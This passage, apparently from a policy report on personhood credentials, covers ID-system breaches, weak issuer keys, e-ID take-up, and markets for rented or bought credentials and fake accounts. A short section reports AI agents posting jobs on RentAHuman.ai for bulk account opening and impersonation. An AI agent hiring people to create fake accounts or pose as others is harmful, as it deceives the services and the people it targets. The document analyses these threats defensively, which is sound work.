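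The largest breach figures come from people with a financial interest in them. In October 2023 the security firm Resecurity found a seller offering records on 815 million Indians, including Aadhaar numbers, for $80,000. The data seem to have come from medical records and not from Aadhaar's own database, which the authority that runs it says nobody has ever breached. Hindustan Times' *Bank of Baroda customers' Aadhaar, account details leaked?* (2026) covers a similar claim about an Indian bank, which a researcher attributed to an extortion group. Even if a sample of leaked records is genuine, it doesn't prove the rest of the claim.

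### Keys that anyone could work out

In 2017, Estonia learned of a flaw in its ID cards. Each card has a chip with private keys for logging in and signing. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that software from the chip's maker, Infineon, used a shortcut to generate RSA keys. They warned the Estonian authorities at the end of August. The flaw affected about 750,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people.

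An RSA public key is the product of two large primes, which have to be secret and unpredictable. To save time, Infineon's software considered only primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where k and a are random and M is the product of many small primes. Suppose M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. An ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210. Dividing 65,537 by 210 leaves 17, and the powers of 17 leave only 12 different remainders, so three-quarters of the possibilities have gone. On the Estonian cards M was the product of the first 126 primes, and the shortcut ruled out almost everything.

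An attacker can try the possible remainders in turn, using a further trick to reduce the number of guesses, and calculate the rest of the prime from the right one. The same pattern appears in the product of the two primes, so anyone could recognise a weak card from its public key. The researchers estimated that cracking one key of the size Estonia used would take up to 141 years on a single processor, or cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. Mass attacks were therefore unrealistic, but someone with a valuable target could afford to crack a single key.

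Estonia suspended the affected certificates on the night of 3 November. People could update their cards from home or at a police office because the chip could also create elliptic-curve keys. At the end of March 2018 the government cancelled the certificates that nobody had updated. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The Indian company eMudhra made a worse mistake with keys that sign other people's certificates. Anyone could recover the private keys of eight of its certificates in under a second (MK, *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*). Six of the certificates were for vouching for websites and two for software (Kumar, 2026, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*). The company said its staff had used weak keys by mistake in April 2025 at a key ceremony, the formal procedure for creating an issuer's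 keys (Hindustan Times, 2026, *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security*).

For about 18 months, anyone who noticed could have forged certificates in eMudhra's name. Browser makers blocked the certificates in October 2026, and eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global market for website certificates. The incident did not involve ID cards, but the company also sells software for national ID programmes, and an ID issuer creates its keys in much the same way.

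### Websites and contractors connected to the register

An intruder can also get data through a service built on top of the register. In July 2021 a man in Tallinn used a flaw in an Estonian government service to download 286,438 ID photographs, requesting them with names and identity codes he already had. The state's Information System Authority confirmed the theft and closed the service, and police arrested him. The authority told people that they didn't need new documents, since nobody could log in to a government service with a photograph.

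France's agency for passports, ID cards and driving licences, the ANTS, had a larger breach in April 2026. Beccuau (2026), the Paris prosecutor, said that a hacker called "breach3d" had offered between 12 and 18 million lines of data for sale, and that the agency had confirmed the data were genuine. The suspect is 15 years old. In the Assemblée nationale's *Fuite des données ANTS*, a junior minister puts the total at 11.67 million accounts. The stolen data included names and email addresses, and in some cases postal addresses and phone numbers, but no biometrics or supporting documents. The low end of the seller's range is close to the minister's total, though a line of data is not the same as a person.

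The French government shut the ANTS portal for 13 days to add stronger login checks. According to *Piratage de l'ANTS*, an MP's question in the Assemblée nationale, the hacker only had to change a digit in a request and called the flaw "really stupid". The government has not confirmed this.

In August 2026 Latvia's road traffic agency confirmed that hackers had taken data on more than 1.2 million people, about two-thirds of the population. The data came from payment receipts going back to 2008 and included identity numbers and number plates (Antoniuk, 2026, *Latvian officials resign after cyberattack exposes data on 1.2 million people*). The agency had no obvious need to keep identity numbers on eighteen-year-old receipts.

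Contractors have long been a weak point in the protection of identity data. In 2012 intruders downloaded files from the Danish police's driving licence register, including identity numbers, from the police's supplier CSC, according to a police statement published by the Danish parliament. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that someone had broken into a customer support contractor, and that photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs might have been exposed. Users had sent the photographs to appeal decisions about their age. The attackers claimed to have more than two million such images, which Discord called false and part of an extortion attempt.

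### The same failures with a personhood credential

The table shows what each country's failure would have done if the country had offered a credential like Ana's, with a separate code for each service and no record of its use at the issuer.

| Failure | Scale and who confirmed it | Would it have revealed where people used their credentials? | Would it have allowed fake people? |
|---|---|---|---|
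| Denmark, register searches, 2026 | 8.8 million people; government | No, unless the codes came from identity numbers | Only if a name and number were enough to enrol |
| India, login for sale, 2018 | Over a billion people searchable; a newspaper, while the authority denied a breach | No, unless the codes came from identity numbers | Only if a name and number were enough to enrol |
| Estonia, weak card keys, 2017 | About 750,000 cards; government | Yes, for each cracked card, if its key also produced the codes | No, but an attacker could take over real people's credentials |
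| Estonia, photographs, 2021 | 286,438 people; government | No | Only if a picture was enough to enrol |
| France, document agency, 2026 | 11.67 million accounts; government | No | Not by itself |
| Discord, ID images, 2025 | About 70,000 people; company | No | Only if a picture was enough to enrol |
| eMudhra, guessable issuer keys, 2025–26 | Eight certificates; company and India's cybersecurity agency | No, with blind or BBS signatures | Yes, without limit, if such a key signed credentials |

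The register breaches would not by themselves have exposed anyone's browsing, because the registers hold no browsing records. But if a user's code were computed from the identity number alone, the thief could find out whose it was by trying the 8.8 million stolen numbers. *SyRA* also starts from ID numbers, so after a breach like Denmark's its only protection would be the secret its issuers share.

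Discord would have gained the most from anonymous credentials. A user could have settled an age appeal with an anonymous proof of being over 18 instead of a photograph, so the contractor would have had no images to leak. This is the strongest argument for them based on breaches, and it applies to every website that now collects IDs.

It doesn't apply to the issuer, which still has to examine people at enrolment. Denmark would need its population register with or without credentials. The issuer would also create a new record of who has enrolled. A thief who took that record would learn who holds a credential and, if it included enrolment times, perhaps which key belongs to whom.

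Stolen personal data would help someone enrol under false identities only if the issuer's checks were weak. About five million of the Danish register's 11 million records belong to people who have died or moved away. If an issuer enrolled anyone who could supply a matching name, address and number, the thief could enrol as the dead, who would never try to enrol themselves and discover the fraud. Requiring a login with the national e-ID, or reading the chip in a passport, would largely prevent this.

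Hijacking an enrolment office is more dangerous than stealing data. HuffPost India reported in September 2018 that a software patch, on sale for about 2,500 rupees, disabled security checks in Aadhaar's enrolment software. The authority that runs Aadhaar dismissed the report and pointed out that it still compared every newcomer's biometrics with those on file. That comparison makes fraud harder, but it would not catch a fake person assembled from biometrics that were not already on file.

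In France, hackers took over car dealers' access to the ANTS site and produced dozens of vehicle registrations in one night, more than a year's worth for one dealer, according to an MP's question in the Assemblée nationale's *Numérisation de procédures ANTS*. The MP asked why nothing had blocked so many registrations in the middle of the night. A daily cap on each office would be an easy precaution for credential issuers too.

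### A stolen issuer key

Anyone with the issuer's private key can sign as many credentials as they like on their own computer, and the forgeries are hard to detect. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, produced at least 531 false certificates, and the company could not reconstruct a complete list. The fraud came to light after a Gmail user in Iran saw a browser warning about a false certificate for Google. The Dutch government, whose own websites relied on DigiNotar, took over its operations, and the company went bankrupt.

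In October 2021, valid EU Covid certificates issued to "Adolf Hitler", a name that made the fraud obvious, circulated online. The European Commission said the cause was misuse of access to national systems, not theft of the signing keys.

A forged personhood credential has no name on it and no real owner who might complain. Suppose a tax office has issued three million credentials, and 200,000 of the holders use an online forum. Over a year, a thief with the office's signing key adds 5,000 invented people to the forum. Its membership grows by 2.5%, and every new account has a valid proof. The tax office can't help the forum check a suspicious account, because the system is designed to prevent the office from recognising credentials it issued. The totals would look impossible only if the forum had more accounts from the tax office than the office had issued credentials.

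The design that Adler and colleagues describe makes this attack easier to detect, because the office publishes a list of valid public keys. The thief would have to add 5,000 keys to a list that everyone can see, and an auditor could compare its length with the number of tax numbers marked as used. A dishonest official who controlled both the list and the tax records could still make the totals match. Blind-signed tokens and BBS credentials have no such list, so their security depends more on keeping the issuer's key secret. The issuer can store the key in special hardware, or split it among several organisations so that stealing one part is not enough.

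Recovery would be harder than in Estonia, which could identify the weak cards and suspend only those. A tax office that discovered a theft couldn't tell forged credentials from genuine ones, so it would have to cancel all three million and sign new ones for the people it had enrolled. The invented people would get no new credentials, since the office has no tax numbers for them. But the fake accounts would stay open unless the forum also made existing users renew.

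### Failures that nobody reports

Published breaches are a poor basis for estimating the odds of such failures, because some breaches go unnoticed. The Danish breach came to light because each search cost money and the intruder made millions of them. Someone who ran a few hundred a day might have produced an ordinary bill. In a question to Denmark's digital affairs ministry, Digitaliseringsministeriet, an MP cited press reports that unauthorised lookups in regional and local government go unnoticed for an average of five months, and in some cases for more than five years.

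Organisations in the EU don't have to report every breach they notice. The Danish justice ministry (Justitsministeriet) quotes the data regulator's explanation that organisations need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Organisations make that judgement themselves. Elsewhere, the record depends on journalists and volunteers. In Legally India's *UIDAI / Aadhaar* (2017), the campaign group SFLC India began compiling Aadhaar leaks from news reports and asked readers to send in more, because it knew the list was incomplete.

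Countries with strict reporting rules and a free press will therefore look worse than countries without them, and Denmark's register may be no weaker than others that have never announced a breach. The bias is greatest for stolen keys, because someone with an issuer's key benefits from keeping quiet and using it sparingly, whereas thieves who sell personal data have to advertise, which is how the French breach became public.

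## Take-up of national e-ID and attitudes to personhood credentials

A personhood credential can't reduce fake accounts much until many people hold one and many services ask for it. Governments have spent two decades trying to persuade people to use national e-IDs, with very uneven results.

### Having an ID and using it online

A government can get almost everyone to hold an ID by making it compulsory, but people may not use it online. India enrolled most of its population by requiring an Aadhaar number for welfare, but most holders still just show a card or a photocopy.

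Estonia makes its ID card compulsory for citizens. People can use the card's chip to log in and sign documents, and both banks and the state accept it. In Sweden, banks issue a digital ID called BankID to their customers, who use it to see their accounts and approve payments. The tax agency accepts it too. Someone who checks their bank balance twice a week uses BankID about 100 times a year for that alone, so they already know how to use it when a tax return is due. Denmark's MitID, which the state and the banks developed together, also covers both banking and public services.

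These countries also have good population registers, widespread online banking and fairly high trust in the state, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most.

The EU's first e-ID regime, created by a 2014 law, gave most people no reason to use it. It was meant to let people log in to public services in other member states with their home e-ID. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021) found that only 59% of the population had access to an e-ID that their state had registered for use abroad. Uptake was low, and the measurable costs had so far exceeded the benefits. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021), only 14% of key public service providers accepted registered e-IDs from other states.

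The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021) explains that states could choose whether to register their e-IDs, and that the law only asked states to encourage private companies to accept the e-IDs. The services mainly concerned the 3% of EU residents who live in a different member state from the one they were born in. Low use is therefore weak evidence of whether Europeans would want an e-ID for everyday purposes. Every service also received a minimum set of data that identified the user, so the regime could not have supported anonymous logins.

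Coverage has since improved. Identity Week's *State of the Digital Decade report monitors progress towards goals for 2030* reports that 93% of the EU population has access to a digital identity, meaning only that they could get one, but that uptake is uneven.

### GOV.UK Verify

Britain tried to build a shared login that was not compulsory and did not rely on bank logins. In 2014 the Government Digital Service, which builds shared government websites, began public trials of GOV.UK Verify. People claiming a benefit or a tax refund chose a company, such as Barclays, Experian or the Post Office, to check their identity and give them a login. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) compared Verify's results with its targets.

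| Measure | Target or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019 |
| Government services using it | 46 by March 2018 | 17 by March 2018, 19 by February 2019 |
| Sign-up attempts that succeeded | 90% | 48% in February 2019 |
| Benefits from 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million, by the Government Digital Service's revised estimate |

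At the 2018 rate of 30,000 new users a week, Verify would have needed another 14 years to reach 25 million. The auditors could not reproduce even the reduced estimate of benefits, and a UK parliamentary committee was also sceptical of it in *Government flagship digital identification system failing its users*.

Many people who wanted to use Verify could not. The 48% success rate excludes people who gave up before choosing a company. Among people who tried to reach the driving licence agency through Verify in 2018, 38% created an account. The details of 8.3% of those didn't match the agency's records, so only about 35% of those who tried got through. The department that runs Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, had planned for 90% of claimants to use Verify, but only 38% could prove their identity with it. The department expected to spend about £40 million over ten years on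 checking people by hand.

Government departments had little reason to persist with Verify. The government did not require them to use it early on, and at least 11 of the 19 services that used Verify offered another way to log in. The tax authority, HMRC, kept its own system, partly because Verify couldn't handle businesses or accountants acting for clients. HMRC estimated that 4% of its customers used Verify. The agency that pays farm subsidies tried Verify, found that its customers struggled with it, and went back to its old registration process.

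The companies charged an average of about £22 for each full identity check. The Government Digital Service had hoped this price would fall as numbers grew, but too few people signed up. It planned to charge departments £1.20 a year per user, but only HMRC paid. Six other departments and agencies left bills totalling £2 million unpaid, though one agency's bill had gone to the wrong address. By September 2018 Verify and its predecessor had cost at least £154 million, or about £53 for each person signed up. The next month the government announced it would stop funding Verify in March 2020.

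### Why some systems spread and others don't

Verify was free for the public to use, so cost explains little of its failure with them. Cost matters more to whoever pays for enrolment. At £22 a check, enrolling 25 million people in a personhood credential would cost £550 million, and few forums would pay £22 per member. An issuer could avoid most of this expense by relying on an e-ID that people already have.

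Legal compulsion is effective at getting people enrolled, as in India, but it can't make up for a bad sign-up process. GOV.UK Verify was the only way to prove identity online for Universal Credit, yet most claimants did not get verified through it.

Everyday use seems the best explanation for the success of bank-run IDs. Swedes, for example, use BankID to pay for things. Having a bank as the issuer isn't enough, since Barclays checked people's identities for Verify, but the login was for government services, which most people visit rarely. A personhood credential would probably need a similar routine use to BankID's, because few people would enrol just to prove occasionally that they are human.

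Trust matters most before a system exists, when voters or politicians can still stop it. It can't fully explain take-up, since the National Audit Office attributes Verify's low take-up to failed sign-ups and reluctant departments, not public distrust.

### Switzerland's vote and Britain's cancelled scheme

Swiss voters rejected an e-ID law in 2021 that would have let private companies issue the ID. On 28 September 2025 they narrowly approved a new law. According to Eitelmann (2026), in *E-ID Schweiz*, only the federal government issues the e-ID under the new law, the e-ID is voluntary, and users decide each time which data to reveal.

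The Swiss e-ID is still not available. In June 2026 the Federal Office of Justice postponed the launch to add security measures in response to developments in AI, and gave no new date, as Netzwoche's *Die E-ID kommt später als geplant* (2026) reports. Swissinfo's *Swiss e-ID delayed to beef up security* (2026) confirms that the e-ID will not arrive in 2026. By October some people wanted to release a slimmed-down version first, according to Inside IT's *E-ID to Go* (2026).

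Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, announced a national digital ID in September 2025, mainly to curb illegal migration and illegal work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, the second-largest on Parliament's records, and critics warned that compulsory ID could increase surveillance. The projected cost was £1.8 billion over three years, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). In July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dropped the scheme before the government had built anything and promised to spend the money on more urgent needs, such as the cost of living.

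Britain has rejected a state digital ID but kept identity checks. Employers must still check that new staff have the right to work, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). Burt (2026) reports in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* that by September, identity checks by certified private companies were close to becoming mandatory, while lawmakers were still debating how a government wallet should work.

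The two cases are consistent with people accepting a voluntary e-ID and resisting a compulsory one, but they are different kinds of evidence. Unlike a referendum, a petition counts only opponents, so three million signatures are little evidence of what everyone else thinks. The second Swiss law also differed from the first in both who would issue the ID and its privacy protections, so the effects of these two changes on the result can't be separated.

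### What people say about personhood credentials

Attitudes to a national e-ID may not carry over to a credential that hides its holder's name. For *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust* (2025), Ayae Ide and Tanusree Sharma of Pennsylvania State University interviewed 23 people about such credentials in October 2024. Nearly all were in the United States or Europe, and each interview lasted about an hour and a half.

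The researchers first asked what participants thought a personhood credential was, then showed them a short video explaining it. Together they discussed six situations where a service might ask for one: a bank, a health provider, a social network, an AI chatbot, a government website and an employer's background check. Finally, participants sketched their own designs and filled in a survey about the issuers and data they preferred.

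Governments were the most trusted issuers overall, followed by nonprofits. Most participants preferred to enrol with a government ID, except for social networks and chatbots. For chatbots they preferred a phone number, with an iris scan second. One participant ruled out a government credential for social media because it would add "another layer of surveillance".

Later slides from the same project, which by then had 27 participants, show a similar pattern. In *Verifying Humanness*, Ide and Sharma report that participants preferred private companies with oversight for social media, and nonprofits or regulated industries for health and financial claims. One person trusted their bank because it was "regulated by HIPPA", apparently meaning HIPAA, the US health privacy law. People may care that an issuer is regulated without knowing what the rules are.

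The preference for government ID partly reflects the situations the researchers chose. A bank or an employer needs to know who someone is, which a personhood credential deliberately hides. Social media is much closer to the credential's intended use, but people were least willing to involve the state there. That reluctance complicates proposals that start from a national ID, which is the easiest way to check that people are distinct.

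### Whether people understood the privacy claim

Before the video, 85% of participants could identify the main goal of a personhood credential, and afterwards all of them could. Their comments suggest that understanding the goal did not convince them of the privacy claim. One participant had heard of World's iris scans and assumed the company kept some of the data. She preferred email because "I know what they are keeping". She was right that World keeps some data, but websites can match email addresses, so email would give her less privacy online.

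Some of the participants' own designs would also undo the privacy protection. One wanted several companies to hold synchronised copies of everyone's documents, so that each could spot misuse by the others. Others suggested a face or fingerprint scan at login, or blocking credentials used from unfamiliar places. These checks would make it harder to lend a credential, but the scans and location records could reveal where and when people used it. Another participant asked for a pass that expires after a set time and proves its holder is real without storing sensitive details, which is much closer to what Adler and colleagues proposed.

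Participants were better educated and more technical than the general public, with about 87% having a degree and 65% a background in technology. If they struggled to judge the privacy claim, most people would probably find it harder to judge. The study is too small to estimate what share of a population would accept a credential, and nobody in it had to enrol or give up an account.

Ide and Sharma also examined existing systems and app reviews. BrightID, which relies on people vouching for each other, frustrated users who didn't know enough people on it. One complained that anyone who hadn't set up recovery contacts had to start again with a new account.

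### Stated attitudes and real behaviour

People often want a digital identity in principle but don't use the one available. The European Commission's evaluation cites a 2019 survey in which a large majority of EU citizens wanted a secure digital identity for online services, but it also found low uptake. Someone can want a convenient ID and still abandon one that works on few websites.

Take-up can also be higher than stated attitudes suggest. Several of Ide and Sharma's participants were uneasy about new kinds of verification, and one said that travelling to an iris scanner was impractical. Yet millions of people have accepted World's iris scans, many in return for cryptocurrency. Surveys can help designers find out what confuses or worries people, but they are a poor way to predict how many will enrol.

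### The two-sided problem

Most people and services will wait for the other group to adopt a credential first, which Ide and Sharma call a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Services that adopt early must choose between losing honest users and letting in bots.

Suppose 1,000 honest people and 1,000 fake accounts try to join a forum each month, and 10% of the honest people already have a personhood credential. If the credential is optional, the fakes simply join without one. If the forum requires it and one in five of the other honest people is willing to enrol, the forum gains 280 honest members and loses 720. In general, the share of honest newcomers it loses is

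(1 − h) × (1 − w)

where h is the share who already have a credential and w is the share of the rest who would get one in order to join. With 90% already enrolled, the forum would lose only 80 people. The same rule that would ruin the forum this year could be nearly painless in ten years' time.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that everyone who tries to enrol succeeds. At Verify's 48% success rate, only about 86 of the 180 willing people would succeed, and the forum would gain 186 honest members instead of 280.

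Optional credentials are more useful when a service counts opinions. The energy board could accept every letter about its solar farm and report separately how many came from credential holders. A campaigner could still send a thousand letters but couldn't inflate the second count. While few people have credentials, that count would leave out most of the public, so the board might be wrong to give it much weight.

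A service can reward credential holders with fewer CAPTCHAs, higher posting limits or a badge. Apple's Private Access Tokens avoid much of the take-up problem because the phone supplies them automatically. This works for showing that a device is genuine, but people would still have to enrol for a new check that each person is distinct.

The EU law that requires member states to offer digital identity wallets also requires the largest online platforms to accept them from users who choose to log in that way. This should give people more places to use a wallet, but it won't keep out bots, because their operators can choose another way to log in.

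Uncertain government policy can discourage companies from launching digital ID services. British property companies abandoned a shared digital ID scheme in June 2026 because of concerns about government policy and a lack of benefits for consumers, according to Glick (2026), *Property sector plans for digital ID collapse over government policy concerns*.

The most promising places to introduce personhood credentials are services where bots harm honest users. One of Ide and Sharma's participants earned money from online surveys and suspected that bots were taking her places. Another was tired of meeting bots in online games. A survey company could require a credential fairly early, because it pays its members and could compensate them for the trouble of enrolling. A discussion forum has less to offer, so it would probably have to wait until its users had a credential for some other reason,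 as Swedes had BankID from their banks before they used it to file their taxes.

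## Markets for borrowed and bought credentials

Once a forum requires a personhood credential, anyone who wants a second account there has a reason to pay for someone else's. The forum can't detect this, because the proof shows only that someone controls a valid secret. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of what fake identities cost, notes that a per-person limit works only to the extent that people can't resell credentials, share them or hand them over to automated agents. The best-documented system where people could do this is Idena, a small cryptocurrency network.

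### Idena's puppeteers

Idena launched in August 2019 to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of newly created coins. Every one to three weeks, all its members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of photographs that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Idena asked for no documents or biometrics. Because everyone took the test at once, most people could manage only one account, and the quickest could manage two or three. An account gained full status after four tests and lost it if its owner kept missing them.

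Idena also made accounts risky to buy. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings as a deposit. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw the deposit, and withdrawing it destroyed the account. A seller could keep a copy of the key, take the buyer's money and then withdraw the deposit.

Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) conclude in *Compressed to 0* that, up to May 2022, bots failed the puzzles and the deposits discouraged people from trading accounts. Operators, whom they call puppeteers, instead paid participants to turn up and solve the puzzles, and kept the keys, the coins and the votes.

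The first sign of pooled accounts on Idena was that groups of accounts kept sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. Then altered versions of Idena's software appeared that hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's developers about a pool of more than 500 people who worked for local currency. An Indonesian operator later turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts. Images from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them.

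An account typically earned $2 to $14 per round for about half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator who paid that wage could keep most of the reward.

Idena put watermarks on the test screens to alert participants, but they had little effect. In March 2021 it let accounts register openly as a pool, so that an operator could do the technical work without holding members' keys. This made the pools visible but also cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%, and the share that people ran on their own fell from 62% to 27%.

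Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 largest pools and traced payments between them to 23 entities. By May 2022 these entities controlled at least 40% of accounts and the distribution of almost half the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts, or roughly 3,000 based on the network's April peak of 15,778.

A blockchain records payments but not the agreements behind them, so friends who trusted one member to handle everything would leave the same trail as a puppeteer with paid workers. Ohlhaver and colleagues think puppeteering is likelier, partly because operators with about 14% of the accounts admitted to paying participants, and partly because almost nobody advertised a service managing accounts for others or complained about one. The lack of advertisements and complaints is weak evidence alone but reasonable alongside the admissions. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he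 and Berman own its coins, so neither had an obvious motive to exaggerate its failure. The distinction hardly matters to a forum, since one operator controls the accounts either way.

A rule that gave each pool a single vote, however many accounts it contained, limited the damage, so people who ran their own accounts held about 89% of the votes. The rule worked because pools saved money by declaring themselves. A campaigner on a forum would gain nothing by declaring a pool, and unlinkable credentials give the forum little other evidence that accounts are pooled.

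Idena paid people to hold accounts, so puppeteers, who controlled other people's accounts, could earn money without selling anything. A credential from a tax office would pay nothing, so a market for it would depend on buyers who wanted the accounts. World's credential is closer to Idena's, because many people enrolled to get its coins.

### Resale of World accounts

In May 2023, sellers were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30, according to a Chinese outlet quoted in Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*. The outlet did not establish whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had enrolled with them. World denied that it had a problem with traded scans, but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud in which World IDs ended up in someone else's app.

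World's denial does not address the easier trade, which is in the keys on users' phones. *zk-X509* observes that nobody can share an iris, so World's approach should in theory prevent lending. But the Orb checks the iris only at enrolment. After that, users prove personhood with the key, which they can transfer to someone else.

More recently, Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* reported that ZachXBT, an online investigator of cryptocurrency fraud, had shared a screenshot of verified World accounts on sale for as little as $0.50. This is a critic's allegation, and an advert is poor evidence that buyers received working accounts. The gap between $0.50 and $30 shows how little anyone outside the market knows about the price.

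### AI agents that hire people

A buyer no longer has to find sellers in person. RentAHuman.ai, a website launched in February 2026, lets software post jobs for people and pay them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 jobs visible there on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. At least 99 came through channels built for programs. People may have posted some of those manually, but several accounts posted jobs within seconds of each other, which suggests automation.

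Most of the jobs were harmless. Eight involved opening accounts in bulk, and four involved passing as another person, for instance in job interviews. The study's price tables show a median price of $25 for all the jobs, including the harmless ones. Its abstract, however, gives $25 as the median for the abusive jobs, and Porcelli repeats that claim. The account-opening jobs offered about $13.

These jobs were only offers, and fewer than 1% of their 12,049 places were filled. Plenty of workers were willing, though, since the median job drew 29 applications in a site's first two weeks. When one of the researchers did a trivial job as a test, nobody accepted the application or paid. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, says the study needs repeating on more platforms and over a longer period before anyone generalises from it.

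Simple screening would have removed much of the abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that flagged 51 of the jobs they considered a security risk and only one harmless job. They accept that a careful poster could reword a job to get past the rules.

### What a fake account costs today

Most large websites ask new users for a phone number and text them a code. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to those codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks their prices daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the index's *Methodology*, its averages give more weight to vendors with more stock.

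In the year to July 2025, a verification code cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. In Japan it cost $4.93, which the researchers attribute to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Prices also varied by platform, with a global average of about $0.10 for X and Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

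The advertised price understates the cost, because some codes don't work. When the researchers tried to verify US accounts on Facebook, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At the 21% rate, a buyer who paid $0.26 for every attempt would spend about $1.24 per account, which is still cheap.

Prices also respond to demand. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Users of these apps can see one another's phone numbers, so a campaign needs local numbers. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another's election. The pattern fits a surge in buying by political campaigns, though the index does not identify buyers.

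### The price of a campaign

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging a system by what an attacker has to pay for a second, third or hundredth identity. For rented credentials the sum is simple. Let A be the number of accounts a campaign needs, N the number that one person may open on the service, and r the price of renting one person's credentials for an epoch. Then

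cost per epoch = (A ÷ N) × r

with A ÷ N rounded up to a whole person.

No published figure gives the going rate for a month's use of a credential, so I use $25 as an illustrative price. If N is 1, a campaign with 10,000 accounts costs $250,000 and one with seven accounts costs $175. If the forum accepts credentials from the tax office, the bank and the nonprofit, and so allows five accounts per person, 10,000 accounts need only 2,000 people and cost $50,000, assuming each person rents out all three credentials for a total of $25.

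The price could be much lower. Idena's puppets had to spend half an hour on each round of tests. At Indonesia's median wage, that time is worth about $0.36, and a seller who only has to hand over a phone gives up less time. The table uses both prices and allows one account per person.

| Accounts needed | Phone-verified US accounts at $0.26 | Rented credentials at $25 | Rented credentials at $0.36 |
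|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (the invented Iranian journalists) | $1.82 | $175 | $2.52 |
| 1,000 (a small swarm) | $260 | $25,000 | $360 |
| 10,000 | $2,600 | $250,000 | $3,600 |
| 7.7 million (the student's comments to the FCC) | $2 million | $192.5 million | $2.8 million |

A credential rented for $25 costs nearly a hundred times as much as a phone-verified account, while one rented for $0.36 costs hardly more than the account. The protection therefore depends on where the sellers live, which a service partly controls through the issuers it accepts. If an energy board accepts only credentials from its own state's tax office, an attacker has to pay what local taxpayers charge. If a global platform accepts issuers everywhere, an attacker can buy wherever credentials are cheapest, unless the platform turns away people from poorer countries.

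Resellers could push the price down further. Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, points out that vendors spread the cost of a SIM card by using it for hundreds of platforms. A credential could be reused in the same way because it produces a fresh nullifier for each service. A broker who rented Ana's credential for $25 could break even by selling one account in her name on each of 50 sites at $0.50 apiece.

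Two things help the defender. First, if the service makes accounts renew each epoch, a campaigner has to pay the rent again each time, whereas a phone-verified account lasts until the platform removes it. With monthly epochs, 10,000 accounts at $25 would cost $3 million a year, though sellers might accept less for a month than for a year. Second, the campaigner has to find 10,000 people and trust all of them to keep quiet. Idena's operators are the best evidence of what is feasible, and the largest documented ones had hundreds or low thousands of people.

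Campaigns that earn little from each account would be the first to stop. About €10 buys 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or roughly five cents each. To match that price, an account rented for $25 a month would have to post about 500 comments a month, enough for a moderator to notice. Sellers of followers and spam would face the same problem. For anyone trying to flood a consultation with millions of letters, the main limit would probably be the number of people willing to rent or sell their credentials, not money.

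A government could afford $250,000 for an influence campaign, so credentials would hamper it mainly by forcing it to recruit people. The cost would barely hinder small operations. Credentials would cost $325 for the Zurich experiment's 13 accounts and $775 for the 31 false answers that would reverse a close poll.

### Handing a credential to an AI agent

If Ana lets her AI assistant use her credential to read a forum and post for her, the forum receives the same proof it would receive from Ana or from a stranger who had paid her. Porcelli treats these cases as identical in form. A renter sells their quota to somebody else's program, a delegator gives it to their own, and a program that takes tokens without permission is "a renter without a sale".

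Designers accept delegation because many people want it and because banning it would mean checking who is at the keyboard throughout every visit, which is closer to surveillance than to anything a credential is meant to do. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes delegation tools that World already offers banks, which combine checks that a live person is present with verification of AI agents.

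The limit per person works better on people who delegate their credentials than on people who rent them out. If Ana's assistant spams the forum, she loses her own account there, so she has a reason to supervise it. A seller who has never heard of the forum loses nothing when it bans the code, and because of unlinkability, the ban doesn't affect the seller's accounts on other sites. The forum could restrain both by limiting how much each account posts, but this would also restrict its most active members.

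### Expiry and repeated checks

Expiry, one of the safeguards that Adler and colleagues propose, makes a credential less useful to a buyer. If credentials last a year, the buyer needs each seller's cooperation again every year, and loses access when a seller has moved, lost interest or found a better offer.

Even frequent rechecking can fail. Idena rechecked people every few weeks, but operators who controlled other people's accounts paid them to come back. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that this puppeteering replaced account trading because trading had become too difficult, so a market in outright sales may mean that a system has not yet taken basic precautions. If so, World's resale problem could become a rental problem once accounts are harder to transfer.

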